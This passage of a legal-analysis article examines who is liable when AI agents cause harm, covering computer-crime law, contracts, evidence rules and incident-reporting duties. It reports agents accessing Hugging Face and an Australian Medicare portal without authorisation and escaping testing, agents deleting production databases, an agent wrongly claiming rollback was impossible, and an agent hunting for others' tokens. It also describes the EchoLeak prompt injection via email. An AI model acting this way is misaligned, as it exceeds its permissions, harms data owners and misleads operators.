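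Hugging Face could also sue under the CFAA. It would usually need to show at least $5,000 in losses, and rebuilding about a third of its infrastructure would easily have cost more than that. It would still have to prove a violation, including intent. The Act bars lawsuits over the negligent design of software, and OpenAI would probably rely on that rule if Hugging Face complained that OpenAI's models or sandboxes were badly designed.

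Australian prosecutors would face the same problem over the Medicare portal. The law firm Sparke Helmore explains that the country's Criminal Code requires proof that a person intended the unauthorised access or modification, and that evidence held abroad could be slow to obtain. OpenAI has accepted that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. That is strong evidence for one element of the offence, but it doesn't show that anyone intended the access.

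The Code's offence of unauthorised access applies only to "restricted" data, meaning data behind an access control. The Medicare server carried out commands from anyone, so OpenAI could argue that there was no control to get past. But the Code also allows a court to find that a company intended an offence if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated it. Bonta blames OpenAI's culture too, but an Australian prosecutor would need evidence that it tolerated break-ins, not just that it was careless about testing.

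Britain may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should be an offence. Australia's review recommended considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps. Such an offence would fill the gap because it wouldn't require anyone to have intended the break-in.

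In an attack like EchoLeak, a human attacker would certainly act with intent. But the attacker only sends an email, and Copilot then reads the files with the employee's permissions. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, argues that cybercrime law does not cover this kind of prompt injection.

### Contracts and a company's own chatbot

For most companies that buy an agent, the contract is the first guide to who is liable. Business software contracts commonly make the customer responsible for whatever happens under its account, which would include commands an agent sends with the customer's token. They also often cap what the provider has to pay, for example at the previous year's fees. Lemkin had run up about $600 in extra charges in his first few days on Replit, so a cap like that could have left him with very little for 100 hours of lost work.

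A contract binds only the parties to it. PocketOS may have agreed to terms with Cursor and Railway that make it responsible for the agent's commands, but the car-rental firms that lost their bookings did not agree to those terms. They could claim against PocketOS under their own contracts, and PocketOS would then have to try to recover the money from its suppliers.

A Canadian case shows how little it helps a company to blame its software. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. This was wrong, and the airline refused him the discount. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied the test for negligent misrepresentation:

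1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. It made an untrue or misleading statement.
3. It was careless in doing so.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
5. The customer lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the claim "a remarkable submission", and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

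The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. But its test would suit a claim over Replit's false statement that rollback was impossible. Replit admitted that its agent lacked the proper documentation, which is some evidence of carelessness. Lemkin would have trouble with the last step of the test, because he tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data.

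A company whose systems an agent has broken into can also sometimes sue for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray points out that someone who breaks a website's terms may be liable for breach of contract even if the CFAA doesn't apply. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. If OpenAI agreed to terms that prohibited unauthorised access, Hugging Face could sue over the breach, usually without proving that it was intentional.

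### What a missing record does to a claim

The person who sues normally has to prove the case, so a missing record tends to protect the company being sued. Moffatt won partly because he had saved a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Sparke Helmore doubts that an individual suing an AI company for invasion of privacy could easily get evidence of what the company did or whether it was reckless.

Claimants can ask a court to order the other side to hand over documents, and can warn it not to destroy any. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all material related to the intrusion, including other accounts and services that its agents had used, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). By then OpenAI had replaced the package server that held the first message board. American federal courts can assume that lost electronic evidence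 was unfavourable, but only if the party that lost it meant to deprive the other side of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server five days before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it would be hard to show that the company was thinking of a lawsuit.

California says it has already had trouble getting records. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, while OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. The two figures may not be counts of the same thing. OpenAI says it has been transparent and cites its technical report and the outside investigation, but neither covers all of the more than 80 cases.

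The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps claimants more. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive deals with missing evidence in two steps.

A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can still try to disprove this. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

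Suppose an agent deletes a family's photographs from a home computer. The family shows that the agent was running when the photographs disappeared, and the court orders the manufacturer to produce the transcript. If the manufacturer has the transcript but refuses to hand it over, the family no longer has to prove the defect. In an ordinary lawsuit, the same refusal might have left them unable to prove it.

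None of the eight affected parties could have claimed under this directive, even if the incidents had happened after 9 December. It compensates individuals, not companies, and it excludes data used for professional purposes, which rules out Lemkin's contact database and PocketOS's bookings. Microsoft's Reprompt flaw affected private users, but the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, not the theft of a copy.

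The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal, would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems in fault-based lawsuits, including those brought by businesses. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### Duties to report and to keep logs

A lawsuit begins after the harm, when some records may already be gone. Several newer laws instead require companies to keep records or report incidents without waiting for a claim.

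| Law | Whom it covers | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and organisations using them | Keep logs for at least six months; providers report serious incidents, generally within 15 days | December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model providers | Document serious incidents and report them without undue delay | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
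| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Few of these rules would have preserved the missing records in the eight cases. A coding agent that manages a database isn't normally a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, which reserves the term for uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. The American laws cover companies that develop frontier models, so Railway and PocketOS have no duty to report under them.

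SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Without such harm, an incident may count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that increased catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach, in which nobody was hurt, may not qualify. Reports under SB 53 go to California's emergency services office, so Services Australia would not have learned of its loss from one, even if it had been filed promptly.

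The EU may be the first to use its powers over the summer's break-ins. Its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

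Both companies' agents broke out during testing, and the AI Act exempts research. Stanciuc reports that some lawyers therefore doubt that the Act applies, while people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's text gives the second view some support, because it requires providers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. A provider that assessed only finished products would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

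### Operator, agent provider or platform

The operator decides whether an agent runs, what task it gets and which credentials it can reach. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even if they meant no harm, because they knew what it could do. This argument applies most strongly to OpenAI, which reduced its models' safeguards, asked them to attack software and had seen them reach the internet before.

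The case for holding customers responsible is much weaker for those such as Crane and Lemkin, who didn't know how much their agents could access. It is weaker still for Copilot's customers, who could not have prevented EchoLeak. An operator should be held responsible for the access it knew about or could easily have checked, and for not keeping a separate copy of critical data.

An agent's provider sees how the agent behaves across many customers and can protect all of them with a single change. Anthropic, for example, already knew that Claude sometimes searched for other people's tokens. Providers may also hold the transcripts, so making them responsible would give them a reason to keep the transcripts and hand them over.

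A provider can reply that it doesn't know what each customer's token gives access to, and that the same agent would do little damage with narrower permissions. Anthropic can add that it published a warning. Replit has the weakest reply of any provider, because it also supplied the database and could have limited the agent's access itself.

The platform often has the last chance to prevent the harm. Railway could have added its 48-hour delay to the API for much less than many customers would have spent protecting themselves separately.

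Platforms can answer that customers pay them to carry out valid commands, and that a delay that saves one company's database may break another's deployment script. That is a good argument against checking every command, but a weak one against making the deletion of a whole database reversible. The argument doesn't apply to Hugging Face or Services Australia, because nobody had given the agents permission to access their systems. Both organizations had weaknesses they should have fixed, but whoever breaks into a system is still responsible for the break-in.

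Many courts can divide a loss between parties according to each one's share of the fault, so a ruling against Railway wouldn't have to clear PocketOS or Cursor. A court would probably need the transcript of the Cursor session to divide the loss fairly.
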